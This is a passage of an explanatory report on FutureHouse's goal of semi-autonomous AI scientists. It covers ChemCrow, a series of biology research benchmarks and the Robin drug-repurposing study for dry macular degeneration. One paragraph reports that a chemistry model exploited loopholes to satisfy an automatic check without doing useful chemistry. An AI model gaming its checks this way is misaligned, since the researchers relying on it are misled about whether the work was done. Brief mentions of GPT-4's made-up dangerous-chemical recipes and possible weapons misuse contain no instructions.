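# FutureHouse's ten-year goal of semi-autonomous AI scientists for biology

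## What FutureHouse promised in 2023, and why it said ten years

FutureHouse is a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco that builds AI systems to do research in biology. Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded it with money from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and announced it on 1 November 2023. They gave themselves ten years to build what they call an AI Scientist, which would form hypotheses, have them tested, analyse the results and revise its hypotheses. The goal is also a forecast, because it sets a date for an ability that no general-purpose system had in 2023. Whether the forecast comes true depends a good deal on how one interprets the goal.

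### The founders and the goal

Rodriques trained as a physicist, then earned a doctorate at MIT studying how the brain works. Winn reported in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* that the idea for FutureHouse dates from that time. Rodriques had come to think that even if scientists already had all the information needed to explain the brain, they would not know it, because nobody has time to read the whole literature. White was a professor of chemical engineering at the University of Rochester. In 2022 OpenAI asked him to look for dangers in GPT-4, then an unreleased language model (an AI model that learns from text and can write, answer questions and produce code).

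In a late-2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*, White described how he and Rodriques joined forces. The organisation's form came from Rodriques, who had earlier helped devise the "focused research organisation", a nonprofit that gets 20 to 50 million dollars and five years to answer one question too big for a university laboratory and too unprofitable for a company. He was considering microscopes and DNA sequencing as subjects when White suggested automating science instead, and they took that idea to Schmidt.

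Semafor's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt to launch AI science moonshot* first reported the project in August 2023 and said that most of the money would come from Schmidt's own fortune. Later funders included Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, according to FutureHouse's *We're building an AI scientist*. FutureHouse's building has a wet lab of about 3,000 square feet for experiments on cells and chemicals.

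In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) set out a ten-year mission to "build semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research", to speed up discovery and give people everywhere access to expert knowledge in science, medicine and engineering. He chose biology for its likely effect on medicine, food and climate, and because he saw human effort as a bottleneck there. A biologist can now test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses in one experiment, but no biologist has time to think up that many, or to read the thousands of papers that come out each day.

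White's reasons were more practical. Testing an idea in biology is often cheap. The gene for a small protein costs about 25 dollars to order, and standard methods exist for making the protein, whereas in chemistry almost every new molecule needs its own recipe. This is true of proteins and sequencing but much less true of work with animals. Rodriques himself told Freethink in 2024 (*Can we automate science?*) that robots were very far from being able to pick up a mouse, anaesthetise it and inject its tail vein.

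As White explained it to The Cognitive Revolution, a semi-autonomous system does much of the intellectual work of research unaided, while people set the question and do or approve some of the steps. For example, people might choose a disease and a group of patients. The system proposes biological mechanisms, then ways to attack them with a drug, and people go back and forth with it at each stage. FutureHouse does not try to automate the laboratory. White thought too many companies had failed at that, so people would still do much of the bench work. He also did not expect that in ten years anyone could tell a system to explore all the genetic material on the planet and come back a year later for the answers.

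### The grounds given at launch

Rodriques's first reason was that engineers could already build all the key components of an AI Scientist, since language represents scientific knowledge and language models can now handle language. He argued this more fully in a January 2025 essay, *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology*. Most AI models for biology take in and produce fixed kinds of data, such as protein sequences, but a typical discovery in *Nature* or *Science* does not fit any such format. For example, he cites a finding in mice that a particular RNA molecule changes the folding of DNA in active neurons and that certain kinds of learning depend on it. Neither a protein model nor a model of cell states can represent that finding. He wrote that every discovery might need its own format, and that only natural language is flexible enough for all of them.

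That is a good argument about what language can express, but it does not establish that the knowledge a scientist needs is written down. The best evidence against this comes from an earlier essay by Rodriques on why biology moves slowly, which New Savanna's *Language Models and future progress in biology* (2022) quotes at length. He complained that authors leave out key details. They may report that a method works on two cell receptors but not that it failed on 20 others, or they may never notice that it needs humid air. He wrote that learning the real limits of a technique usually takes six months of working with it.

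Later evidence supports this. Guo (2026) interviewed 12 people doing hands-on laboratory and field work in subjects from biochemistry to nuclear fusion, and found that one of three barriers to using AI there was that it could not match people's tacit knowledge. The sample is small and only partly biological. FutureHouse's own experience is more telling. White recalled in Latent Space's *Automating Science* that the team behind Kosmos, FutureHouse's 2025 system, failed for weeks with literature alone and succeeded after adding data analysis.

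The second reason was that building an AI Scientist requires practicing scientists. Go and StarCraft have rules and a winner, so a program can play millions of games and learn from the results. Rodriques wrote that science has neither, and that human scientists on real projects are "the closest thing we have to ground truth". This was the argument for an in-house wet lab, where biologists would use the systems daily and find where they failed.

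FutureHouse's own experience supports the first half of this. When White's team trained a chemistry model to produce molecules with an exact number of each atom, a goal that a computer can check, the model kept finding loopholes that satisfied the check without doing useful chemistry. The second half has less support. The team also tried and failed to train on people's ratings of hypotheses, because the raters responded to tone and to how practical an idea sounded rather than how much it would matter if true. Experiments are a better substitute for a score than scientists' opinions are. Rodriques said as much to Freethink, calling experiments the "oracle" that tells researchers whether their ideas are correct. There is still a case for the wet lab, then, though for a somewhat different reason from the one he first gave.

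### ChemCrow

The third ground was a working example. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) presented ChemCrow, an early agent for chemistry. White was one of the senior researchers. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a literature search or a code notebook, over many steps. ChemCrow consisted of GPT-4 and 18 tools. The model wrote out its reasoning about the state of the task, named a tool and supplied the input. Text generation then paused while ordinary software ran the tool and pasted in the result. The model continued from there, repeating these steps until it reached an answer.

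White had seen why the tools were necessary. GPT-4 on its own gave him convincing recipes for dangerous chemicals, but when he drew the structures and traced the atoms from step to step, he found that the chemistry was made up.

When asked to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent, ChemCrow searched for a compound, chose DEET, planned the reaction and sent the procedure to a robotic chemistry platform at IBM. Such procedures often fail the platform's checks at first, for example because they call for too little solvent, and ChemCrow revised them until they passed. It made three catalysts in the same way. In another test, people gave it data on coloured compounds and had it train a small statistical model to suggest a new one that would absorb light at 369 nanometres. Chemists made the suggested molecule, which was new but absorbed at 336 nanometres.

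ChemCrow is only partial evidence that an AI Scientist for biology is possible. It showed that a language model with tools can carry a plan through to a physical product, which many people doubted in early 2023. But chemists already knew DEET and all three catalysts, and on easy tasks like these, including DEET, GPT-4 without tools gave answers that were as good or better, largely from memory. Expert chemists clearly preferred ChemCrow's answers on harder tasks. But it never formed a hypothesis and revised it when an experiment proved it wrong. It also relied on a robot that could do the whole job, and biology has few such robots.

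### Where the ten years came from

None of these reasons supports ten years in particular. FutureHouse could just as well have said four years if all the components were available in 2023, or twenty if bench scientists have the missing knowledge.

The closest thing to a derivation of the ten-year figure is in how FutureHouse was funded. A focused research organisation gets five years and has to meet milestones. White told The Cognitive Revolution that FutureHouse was meant to have a similar scale but a goal it might not reach in five years, though by then it might know whether the goal was reachable. Rodriques told Duoto in March 2025, in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, that the founders could not write clear milestones at the start because the idea of an AI Scientist was so new and nebulous. On this account, ten years means something like "clearly more than five", which is a sensible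 way to set up a laboratory but a weak basis for a forecast.

Rodriques's other predictions fit a ten-year span only loosely. In 2022 he expected every laboratory to have an AI expert on the whole of biology "within a few years at most". In 2024 he hoped for robots that could handle pipettes and plates within five years. He thought high-quality discoveries were possible in two or three years, and was reasonably confident of Nobel-level ones by 2050. He expected AI to do the thinking sooner than the manual lab work, so the date for a complete AI Scientist depends on how much manual work the term includes. In 2025, Rodriques and White introduced their commercial spinout in *Announcing Edison Scientific*. They recalled that they had expected even semi-autonomous research to take the full ten years, and wrote that their vision now felt "immediately within reach".

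Reactions in 2023 mostly concerned issues other than the ten-year timeline. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google CEO Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023) called the goal lofty but described the product more modestly, as an assistant for the laboratory. Chemistry World's *Future House wants to build an AI biologist* stressed that the project built on ChemCrow. Semafor expected more questions about Schmidt's influence, given his role in US defence policy, and noted that the nonprofit might one day spin off companies, as it later did. According to Slashdot's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Bets AI Will Shake Up Scientific Research* (2023), Rodriques conceded that such tools make errors and that people could use them to devise weapons.

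### How to tell whether it has come true

The founders planned to measure their progress with a "Challenge Book" of tasks that an AI Scientist should be able to do. Rodriques gave two examples in the announcement. The first was to design primers for cloning mScarlet into a particular plasmid, which is routine work with a checkable answer. Primers are short pieces of DNA that mark out the stretch to copy, mScarlet is a gene for a red fluorescent protein, and the plasmid is a ring of DNA that carries genes into cells. The second example asked, "This cell isn't clustering with the other cells in my dataset. Why not?" The cell might be dying, two cells might have stuck together, or the biologist might have found a new cell type, and telling these apart takes judgement. Rodriques wrote that no AI system could then do even the simplest task in the book. However, he set no pass mark, and a system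 could do every such task on request without ever choosing a task itself.

FutureHouse's statements suggest three ways the forecast as a whole could be judged. The most literal is whether semi-autonomous agents exist, meaning agents that do much of the intellectual work of a research project while people set the question and help along the way. This is how FutureHouse worded its mission, and the founders recall expecting it to take ten years.

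Another is scale. Rodriques wrote that in ten years AI Scientists would allow every human scientist to perform 10 or 100 times more experiments and analyses than in 2023. This target is harder to measure than it looks because it combines experiments and analyses, which grow at very different rates. White described a search that runs a simple question against the literature a thousand times, at about 50 cents each time. At that price, analyses can increase a hundredfold without any more experiments. Because the target covers every scientist, it also depends on access and cost as well as ability.

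The hardest test is the quest test, which appears in an older version of FutureHouse's *We're building an AI scientist*. That version divides the automation of science into four layers. The bottom layer is tools, such as programs that predict protein structures. The second is assistants, agents that carry out one specific task. The third is the AI Scientist, which keeps a model of what is known and updates it with new data. The top layer is a human with a quest. By this test, the AI Scientist exists once a person can give a system a quest and have it come up with hypotheses, conduct experiments, analyse the data and write the paper.

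The quest test requires more than semi-autonomy. It includes the experiments, which White left largely to people. Even a laboratory full of robots needs someone on call. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes how a jammed rack or a spilled sample at the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials overnight, can mean an alert to a sleeping graduate student. The test could still fit the goal if the system were allowed to order experiments from human technicians, and White thought it mattered little whether that was called autonomous or semi-autonomous. The quests are also enormous. FutureHouse's examples are to figure out how the human brain works and to become able to deliver any gene to any cell in the body. These are much closer to the open-ended missions that White did not expect a system to manage in ten years than to his example of one disease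 and one group of patients.

There is no formal rule for which measure of success will apply in 2033, and the founders named no judge. The choice matters because a loose enough definition was met before FutureHouse existed. Ross King's robot scientist Adam produced new scientific knowledge in 2009, as Robohub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science* (2026) recounts, and nobody concluded that the automation of biology was complete. White has since proposed a stricter definition, which FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* adopts. It requires a system to take a general direction of discovery and produce experimental results, analysis and a paper on a novel discovery that could pass peer review. FutureHouse says no system, including its own, has fully met this definition.

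As early as March 2025, White told Duoto that FutureHouse wanted to measure itself by novel discoveries. He called this "like our five-year KPI" (key performance indicator), but did not say when the five years began. He compared the systems to doctoral students, who he said can be judged only by what they find in the laboratory, not by their exam marks.

FutureHouse has changed the wording of its mission. By August 2025 the mission was "automating scientific discovery", and the current version describes an AI Scientist that would automate basic research and speed it up, for the benefit of human health. The current wording omits both "semi-autonomous" and the ten-year timeline.

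## Benchmark tests of single research tasks

The Challenge Book only listed examples, so FutureHouse wrote benchmarks to score AI systems. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with known answers that anyone can use to compare systems. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,946,250 over two years for the work, as part of its programme on risks from advanced AI.

### LAB-Bench

In July 2024, FutureHouse released LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark, a set of 2,457 multiple-choice questions. Rodriques explained in *LAB-Bench* (2024) that most tests of AI in science measured knowledge, and that he wanted to measure whether a model could do small pieces of research work. The tasks include finding a fact in a paper or database, reading a figure, manipulating a DNA sequence and troubleshooting a lab protocol. The hardest part is a set of 41 Cloning Scenarios, multi-step problems that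 would each take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes.

People did far better than every model on every part, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slightly more precise at reading tables. The comparison was uneven, because people could use any tools except AI chatbots and the models had none. But reading a figure doesn't require tools, and every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance on figures.

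Multiple choice also rewards guessing. On the Cloning Scenarios, some models beat chance by declining the hard questions and ruling out unlikely options on the easy ones, though they could not work out any of the answers. The human score on that part is doubtful too, since many evaluators did not think such long questions were worth their time. FutureHouse kept 20% of LAB-Bench private to check whether models had been trained on the published questions. If a model does much better on those than on the private ones, it was probably trained on the answers.

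### PaperQA2 and the literature questions

LitQA2, the literature part of LAB-Bench, has 248 questions about obscure findings in very recent papers. Experts chose facts that appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract, and ideally not anywhere else. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) used these questions to design and test PaperQA2, an agent that searches the literature.

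PaperQA2 turns the question into keywords, searches for papers and splits their text into passages. It ranks the passages by similarity to the question and passes the top 30 to a language model, which summarises each one with the question in mind and scores its relevance. It can also find more papers by following citations to and from the relevant ones. A language model then uses the best summaries to write an answer with citations. The agent decides which step to take next, so it can try other keywords when a search finds little.

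Accuracy fell significantly when Skarlinski and colleagues fixed the order of the steps instead of letting the system choose, and also when they pasted in raw passages instead of summaries. Summaries written by weaker models such as GPT-3.5 gave worse results than no summaries, so this design would probably have failed a year or two earlier.

LitQA2 lets a model decline to answer, so it has two scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and precision is the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. Suppose a model declines two of ten questions and answers six of the other eight correctly. Its accuracy is 6/10, or 60%, and its precision is 6/8, or 75%. If it had guessed at the two it declined and got one right, its accuracy would have risen to 70% and its precision would have fallen to 70%.

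For the human comparison, FutureHouse recruited nine people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had about a week, could use anything online and earned $3 to $12 a question depending on how well they did. PaperQA2 declined about 22% of the questions. Its precision was significantly higher than the biologists' (85.2% against 73.8%), and its accuracy was about the same as theirs (66.0% against 67.7%). On this test, "superhuman" means that PaperQA2 was wrong less often when it answered, not that it answered more questions correctly. FutureHouse had tuned the agent on its own test, but it also wrote 101 new questions after most of the engineering was done, and accuracy on those was not significantly different.

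Skarlinski and colleagues then had the agent write encyclopedia articles about human genes, under the name WikiCrow. They chose 240 genes that already had full Wikipedia articles, drew 375 statements from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles, and asked experts to check each statement against its citation without knowing which set it came from. The citations did not support 13.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 24.9% of Wikipedia's. Another 3.5% of WikiCrow's statements and 13.6% of Wikipedia's had no citation. Each WikiCrow article took about eight minutes and cost about $4.50. The experts' checks are good evidence that the agent reports its sources faithfully, but weaker evidence about the articles as a whole, because experts who check single statements cannot tell whether an article left out something important.

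White told Duoto that by March 2025 FutureHouse's latest models scored 90% on LitQA, compared with about 67% for people. He added that the test did not represent real science and was "more like trivia questions". That description is fair, since each question has a single, already published answer. But a system must be able to find published facts to tell whether its own idea is new. White also pointed to WikiCrow as a sign that skill at trivia carries over to broader writing. FutureHouse put the literature agents on a public platform in May 2025. Winn reported that it renamed PaperQA as Crow and offered it alongside Falcon, which reviews more sources, and Owl, which checks whether anyone has already done a given experiment.

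### Training on scientific tasks

Questions with known answers can also serve as training material. *Aviary* (2024) presented software that turns a research task into an environment where an agent picks a tool, sees the result and repeats this until it answers. PaperQA2 became one such environment, and the team held back 49 of the LitQA2 questions as a final test. According to Duoto's summary, the main result was that open-source models with modest computing resources could beat people at literature research and at reasoning about DNA constructs.

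*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) introduced ether0, a language model with 24 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its training alternated between imitating good solutions and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. ether0 could solve molecular design and synthesis problems that models without step-by-step reasoning often could not solve at all. But it does not use tools, and because it learned mainly from organic molecules, its developers did not expect it to do well on crystals and other inorganic materials.

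Both projects relied on answers that a program can check, which FutureHouse did not have for hypotheses.

### BixBench

*Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that tests analysing data rather than finding facts. The team collected 53 real analyses from experts in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer. Each came with a hypothesis, a dataset and the expert's code. A language model drafted questions from these, and analysts approved, edited or rejected each one, leaving 296. To answer a question, an agent has to explore the data, write and run code, and interpret the result.

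Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 9%. There was no human score to compare them with. When the agents had to choose from a list of options, they did only slightly better than random guessing, and about as well as a model that answered from memory without looking at the data. This poor result suggests that the benchmark's answers had not leaked into training data.

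Rodriques and colleagues wrote that saturating BixBench, or scoring so high that it no longer separates good models from better ones, would be a major breakthrough. Models came close in little more than a year. By June 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 80.5%, according to LLM Stats. Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the benchmark. *BixBench-Verified-50*, a subset of 50 questions, removed some faulty questions and corrected the expected answers to others. K-Dense reported that its agent got 45 of the 50 right.

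This is rapid progress on work that bioinformaticians do, but each question requires one result from an analysis that an expert has already completed. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* argues that such tests do not quite show whether a model can find creative solutions to messy, open-ended problems.

### The harder tests of 2026

Much of LAB-Bench also became too easy for models. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reports scores near the maximum or above human level on several parts of the older benchmark, including the Cloning Scenarios. In 2024, Rodriques thought that high accuracy on those scenarios would probably be enough to make an AI system useful to molecular biologists.

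LABBench2 suggests that the multiple-choice format had made the models look better than they were. It comes from Edison Scientific, FutureHouse's commercial spinout, which now publishes the benchmarks. It has more than 1,900 tasks, and models must write their own answers and often find the source themselves. On comparable tasks their accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on LAB-Bench. The best scores on the leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *LABBench2*, vary widely:

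| Task | Questions | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fact in a clinical trial record | 120 | 93% |
| Find a fact in a research paper | 168 | 85% |
| Read a figure supplied as an image | 101 | 66% |
| Find the right paper, then read its figure | 101 | 43% |
| Find a fact in a biological database | 86 | 45% |
| Analyse or edit a DNA or protein sequence | 400 | 44% |
| Find a fact in a paper's supplementary files | 125 | 37% |
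| Design a complete cloning procedure | 14 | 36% |

Searching ordinary text is close to solved. Models do much worse when the information is in a database or a supplementary file, or when one wrong letter in a long sequence makes the answer wrong. The leaderboard has no human scores. It was last updated in March 2026, according to Edison Scientific's *Benchmarks*, so it does not include the stronger models released since.

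*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent scores for data analysis, using 20 tasks built from published studies. For each task, an agent gets a research objective, instructions on methods and the study's raw data, which average 67 gigabytes. Across all the tasks, it must reproduce 138 outputs, such as tables of the genes that are more active in one group of cells than in another. A program compares each output with the published one and passes it if the two are close enough to have the same biological meaning.

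In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, the highest of 13 models. By mid-October the leaderboard in Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026) showed Gemini 4 Argon first with 52.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 second with 51.5%. The gain in the top score was small, less than the five points each of the 20 tasks is worth. In the August tests an average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost 43 dollars. Scores averaged only 10% on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data, and many of the weakest attempts stopped early or kept retrying a failed step. Some errors were clerical. Claude Opus 5, for example, lost points on three tasks because it formatted some files incorrectly.

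BixBench3 is the closest of these tests to semi-autonomous research, because a person sets the question and the agent works alone for hours. But Koch and colleagues also had to specify every analysis for the agent, since a different but valid method could produce different outputs and fail. They point out that a high score would not show that an agent can decide which questions or analyses are worth pursuing. In White's description of semi-autonomy, the system also proposes biological mechanisms and ways to attack them, which BixBench3 does not test.

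### The two tasks from the launch announcement

The simpler of the two examples that Rodriques gave in 2023 was designing primers to clone a gene into a plasmid. LABBench2 includes primer design, and a program grades each answer by simulating the copying reaction with the model's primers. Laurent and colleagues found that primer design was among the weakest skills of every model they tested. The idea is simple, but the model has to pick out part of a long sequence and reproduce it without error.

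Models did much better on sequence problems in general when they could run code. They did very badly when they had to look up the sequences themselves, which Rodriques's task also requires because it gives only the names of the gene and the plasmid. So in early 2026, a general-purpose model was not reliable for this task. A current model with the right sequence files and standard cloning software can probably do it, but the published scores are too old to confirm that.

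The other example was a cell that does not cluster with the rest of a dataset. A language model can easily list the usual explanations, but it must also decide which one is true and change the analysis to match. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark for this sort of judgement, in which researchers must decide "whether a pattern reflects biology or noise". The benchmark's 129 problems use simulated data that may contain errors, and each would take an expert an estimated 10 to 40 hours without AI.

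In June 2026 GPT-5.5 solved 12.0% of these problems and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0%. According to *GeneBench-Pro*, models often completed much of the work and detected the warning signs in the data, but continued with an analysis that those signs should have ruled out. Such a model might well note that the odd cell looked like two cells stuck together and still report it as a new cell type.

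## The Robin experiment: a drug candidate for blindness

In early 2025, FutureHouse tried to have an AI system propose a biological mechanism and revise its ideas after an experiment, neither of which the benchmarks had required. The system, Robin, starts from the name of a disease and proposes existing drugs that might treat it. The team chose dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a common cause of blindness in old age that has few treatments. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) reported a promising candidate, ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma. They described Robin's approach as "semi-autonomous", the word FutureHouse had used at its launch.

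### From the name of a disease to 30 drugs

Robin coordinates three agents. Two are literature agents, Crow, which writes short answers, and Falcon, which writes long reports. The third, Finch, which FutureHouse introduced with BixBench, analyses data by writing and running code in a notebook. OpenAI's o4-mini uses the agents' reports to write the hypotheses.

Robin began with general questions about dry AMD and reviewed 151 papers to answer them. It then proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease. For each, Crow described an assay, a laboratory test on cultured cells that would show whether a drug affects the mechanism. The top-ranked proposal concerned retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) cells, which keep the eye's light-sensing cells working, partly by engulfing and digesting waste (phagocytosis). RPE cells get worse at this with age, and more so in people with AMD, so Robin proposed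 looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis.

Robin then followed much the same procedure for drugs. Crow reviewed about 400 papers on RPE phagocytosis and existing treatments, Robin proposed 30 drugs, and Falcon wrote a report on the strengths and weaknesses of each. The instructions were to propose drugs that a laboratory could buy and that nobody had tested against the disease.

ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026), a think tank's commentary, gives the time for reading all 551 papers as about 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 540 hours by hand. That estimate allows about an hour per paper, but a specialist would skim or skip most of them, so the real saving is probably smaller.

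### How Robin ranked its ideas

Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged the proposals two at a time and picked the better one. It compared all 45 possible pairs of the ten assays. The 30 drugs made 435 possible pairs, so Robin chose 300 at random to save time and computing.

Robin used the Bradley-Terry-Luce model to turn these verdicts into a ranking. The model gives each drug a positive strength, s, and assumes that

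P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the judge's actual verdicts most likely. Suppose drugs A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. A should then beat B 67% of the time, or 4/(4+2), B should beat C 67% of the time, or 2/(2+1), and A should beat C 80% of the time, or 4/(4+1). The model can therefore rank A above C even if the judge never compared them, so it can rank all the drugs without verdicts on all 435 pairs. On average, each drug took part in 20 comparisons.

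The team asked experts to compare pairs of Robin's drug proposals, then had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro draft the judge's prompt from their choices. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about 3.3 if both had been picked at random from a list of 30. The agreement is good, but partly because the prompt was based on experts' preferences.

When the same pair came up again, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time and the experts did so 61% of the time. Random choices would match 50% of the time, so the experts were barely consistent and are an unreliable standard for evaluating the judge. But the judge's consistency doesn't show that it was right, since a judge that always picked the longer report would be 100% consistent.

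### Two rounds in the laboratory

FutureHouse's scientists tested the leading drugs on ARPE-19 cells, a standard line of human RPE cells. They grew the cells in 96-well plates, let them mature for a week and added the drugs. An hour later they added beads that glow only in the acidic compartment where a cell digests what it has engulfed. After three more hours, they used a flow cytometer to measure how brightly each cell glowed, since brighter cells had taken in more beads. For comparison, some wells received only DMSO, the solvent for the drugs.

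Ghareeb and colleagues wrote that they tested Robin's top five candidates in the first round, but FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as ten. The preprint lists doses for 20 treatments, which fits ten in each of two rounds. The first-round hit was Y-27632, a research compound that blocks the enzyme Rho kinase (ROCK). It nearly doubled phagocytosis, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, and a human analysis of the data gave the same result.

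Robin then suggested sequencing the RNA of cells treated with Y-27632 to see which genes the drug made more or less active. The scientists ran the experiment, and Finch compared treated with untreated cells and found that the activity of one gene, ABCA1, had risen threefold. ABCA1 makes a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells, and RPE cells need it to stay healthy. Researchers had already identified a related gene, ABCA4, as a possible target for treating macular degeneration, so ABCA1 might be another.

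The experiment doesn't show whether ABCA1 helps to cause the extra phagocytosis or only responds to it. Ghareeb and colleagues noted that any drug that strongly increases phagocytosis might change gene expression in the same way. They also sequenced cells treated with Y-27632, not ripasudil, so they didn't test whether ripasudil raises ABCA1. It may well do so, because both drugs block ROCK.

Ripasudil came from a second list of drugs that Robin drew up using the first round's results. The scientists tested ten of these, and ripasudil increased phagocytosis more than Y-27632 did. Japan approved ripasudil for glaucoma in 2014, according to *The Application of Rho Kinase Inhibitors in the Management of Glaucoma*, so doctors already know a good deal about its safety in the eye, which makes it a much more practical candidate than Y-27632. It is also a fairly obvious choice, because anyone who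 had just seen one ROCK inhibitor work would want to try an approved one next.

### How large was the effect?

Finch's analysis showed that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while human analysts found a 1.75-fold increase. Both used the same measurements, so the difference must come from the analysis.

An analyst has to decide which signals come from single living cells, how to correct for differences between plates, and how much background light to subtract. The choice of background alone can greatly change the result. Suppose untreated cells measure 100 units and treated cells 175, a 1.75-fold increase. Subtracting 88 units of background from both leaves 12 and 87, a more than sevenfold increase.

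It is not clear that this is what happened. Ghareeb and colleagues did not explain the gap. The only difference they described was that the human analysts removed background signal using wells without beads, but the paper described this signal as minimal. Finch can also give different results when it repeats an analysis with the same data and prompt, so Robin can launch ten trajectories, or complete runs, and look for a consensus. The 7.5 may have come from an unusual choice in one of them.

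The number was much lower when *Nature* published the work in May 2026. Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug candidates* (2026) quotes a 1.89-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives the same figure, beside a human result that was still 1.75. This suggests that the team had reanalysed the old data and that the 7.5 was wrong. Finch still picked out a drug that worked, but anyone who relied on it alone would have greatly overestimated the effect. ITIF reports that Finch scored 47.9% on biostatistics tasks and 15.3% on bioinformatics tasks, so its results needed checking.

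A difference in dose also weakens the comparison between the two drugs. The scientists used the highest concentration of each drug that they found in the literature, 100 micromolar for ripasudil and 20 micromolar for Y-27632, so ripasudil may have done better only because the cells received five times as much of it. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledged that a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer incubation. The revised figure for ripasudil is also no higher than the near-doubling that Y-27632 produced in the first round. There is therefore little evidence that the drug Robin found in its second round is stronger, though it is more usable.

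### What people did

Rodriques and colleagues overstated Robin's role when they wrote that people carried out the physical experiments but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". People chose the disease, decided how many drugs to test and set the doses. Robin supplied only an outline of each experiment, so people also had to work out the exact protocol. After the sequencing, a person matched the RNA fragments to the human genome before Finch analysed them. White told Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that people also wrote the manuscript.

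The team also changed the assay. Robin had suggested giving the RPE cells fragments of light-sensing cells, which RPE cells clear away in the eye, but the team used *E. coli* beads because they were available. A drug that helps cells take in bacterial material may not help them clear the eye's own waste.

The prompts for Finch contained much expert knowledge. The prompt for the bead experiment specified which control wells to use for picking out single living cells, called for a correction if the plates differed, and recommended a statistical test. A biologist who can write such a prompt has already planned much of the analysis, and Ghareeb and colleagues conceded that Finch relied heavily on prompts like this to give reliable results.

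Robin originally chose which tool to use next, but it almost always called the tools in the same order. The team therefore fixed the order in a notebook, which was more stable and easier to use. Robin now follows a general strategy that people wrote: find a mechanism, then an assay, then existing drugs. It can suggest a follow-up experiment, as it did with the RNA sequencing, but it can't decide that a disease calls for a different kind of project.

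Even so, Robin's work on one disease was roughly what White meant by semi-autonomous research, and it came less than 19 months after FutureHouse's launch. The team went from the idea for Robin to a submitted paper in two and a half months.

### Was the idea new?

Ghareeb and colleagues claimed that Robin was the first to propose ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD because of their effect on phagocytosis. They acknowledged that other researchers had suggested these drugs for wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the eye.

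The parts of the idea were already in the literature. When the team looked into why Robin had suggested Y-27632, they found that its search had turned up one paper on the drug's effect on phagocytosis, a 2023 article about RPE cells in AMD. It described how the drug improved phagocytosis in poorly performing cells from human donors. The preprint also cites a 2021 study by Mao and Finnemann, which found that blocking ROCK restored phagocytosis in RPE cells that lacked an important receptor.

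Robin was also not the first to look for drugs that increase RPE phagocytosis. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already screened compounds for this effect in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform* (2020). *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* had even tested ripasudil on RPE cells, though it studied inflammation, which it linked to AMD, rather than phagocytosis. Robin's new contribution seems to have been the specific proposal to treat dry AMD by using a ROCK inhibitor to increase phagocytosis.

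Critics on Twitter called this "obvious in retrospect". White told Tran that this reaction was great because it meant people believed the idea, and that helping patients was what mattered in the end. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought anyone in the field would have recognised it as a meaningful hypothesis. The FutureHouse team replied that, to their knowledge, nobody else had proposed it, and that it would have been very hard to reach without their agents. They agreed that it was no "move 37", the startling move played by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016.

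An idea can be obvious in retrospect and still go unnoticed for years. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that also protects hearing. By 2010 scientists understood how the drug acts on cells, and the protective effect follows from that action, but they discovered the effect only ten years later, by screening many drugs. A system that finds such connections sooner would be valuable even if it never produced a truly original idea.

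But it is hard to tell how much Robin added. The 2025 study did not test a list of drugs chosen by eye specialists for comparison, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have done as well. Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine commented in *Nature* on Robin and a similar system from Google. According to Clinical Laboratory International, he observed that the two systems' successful hypotheses largely recombined known facts, and he thought it an open question whether such systems could go further.

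### What the 2026 publication added

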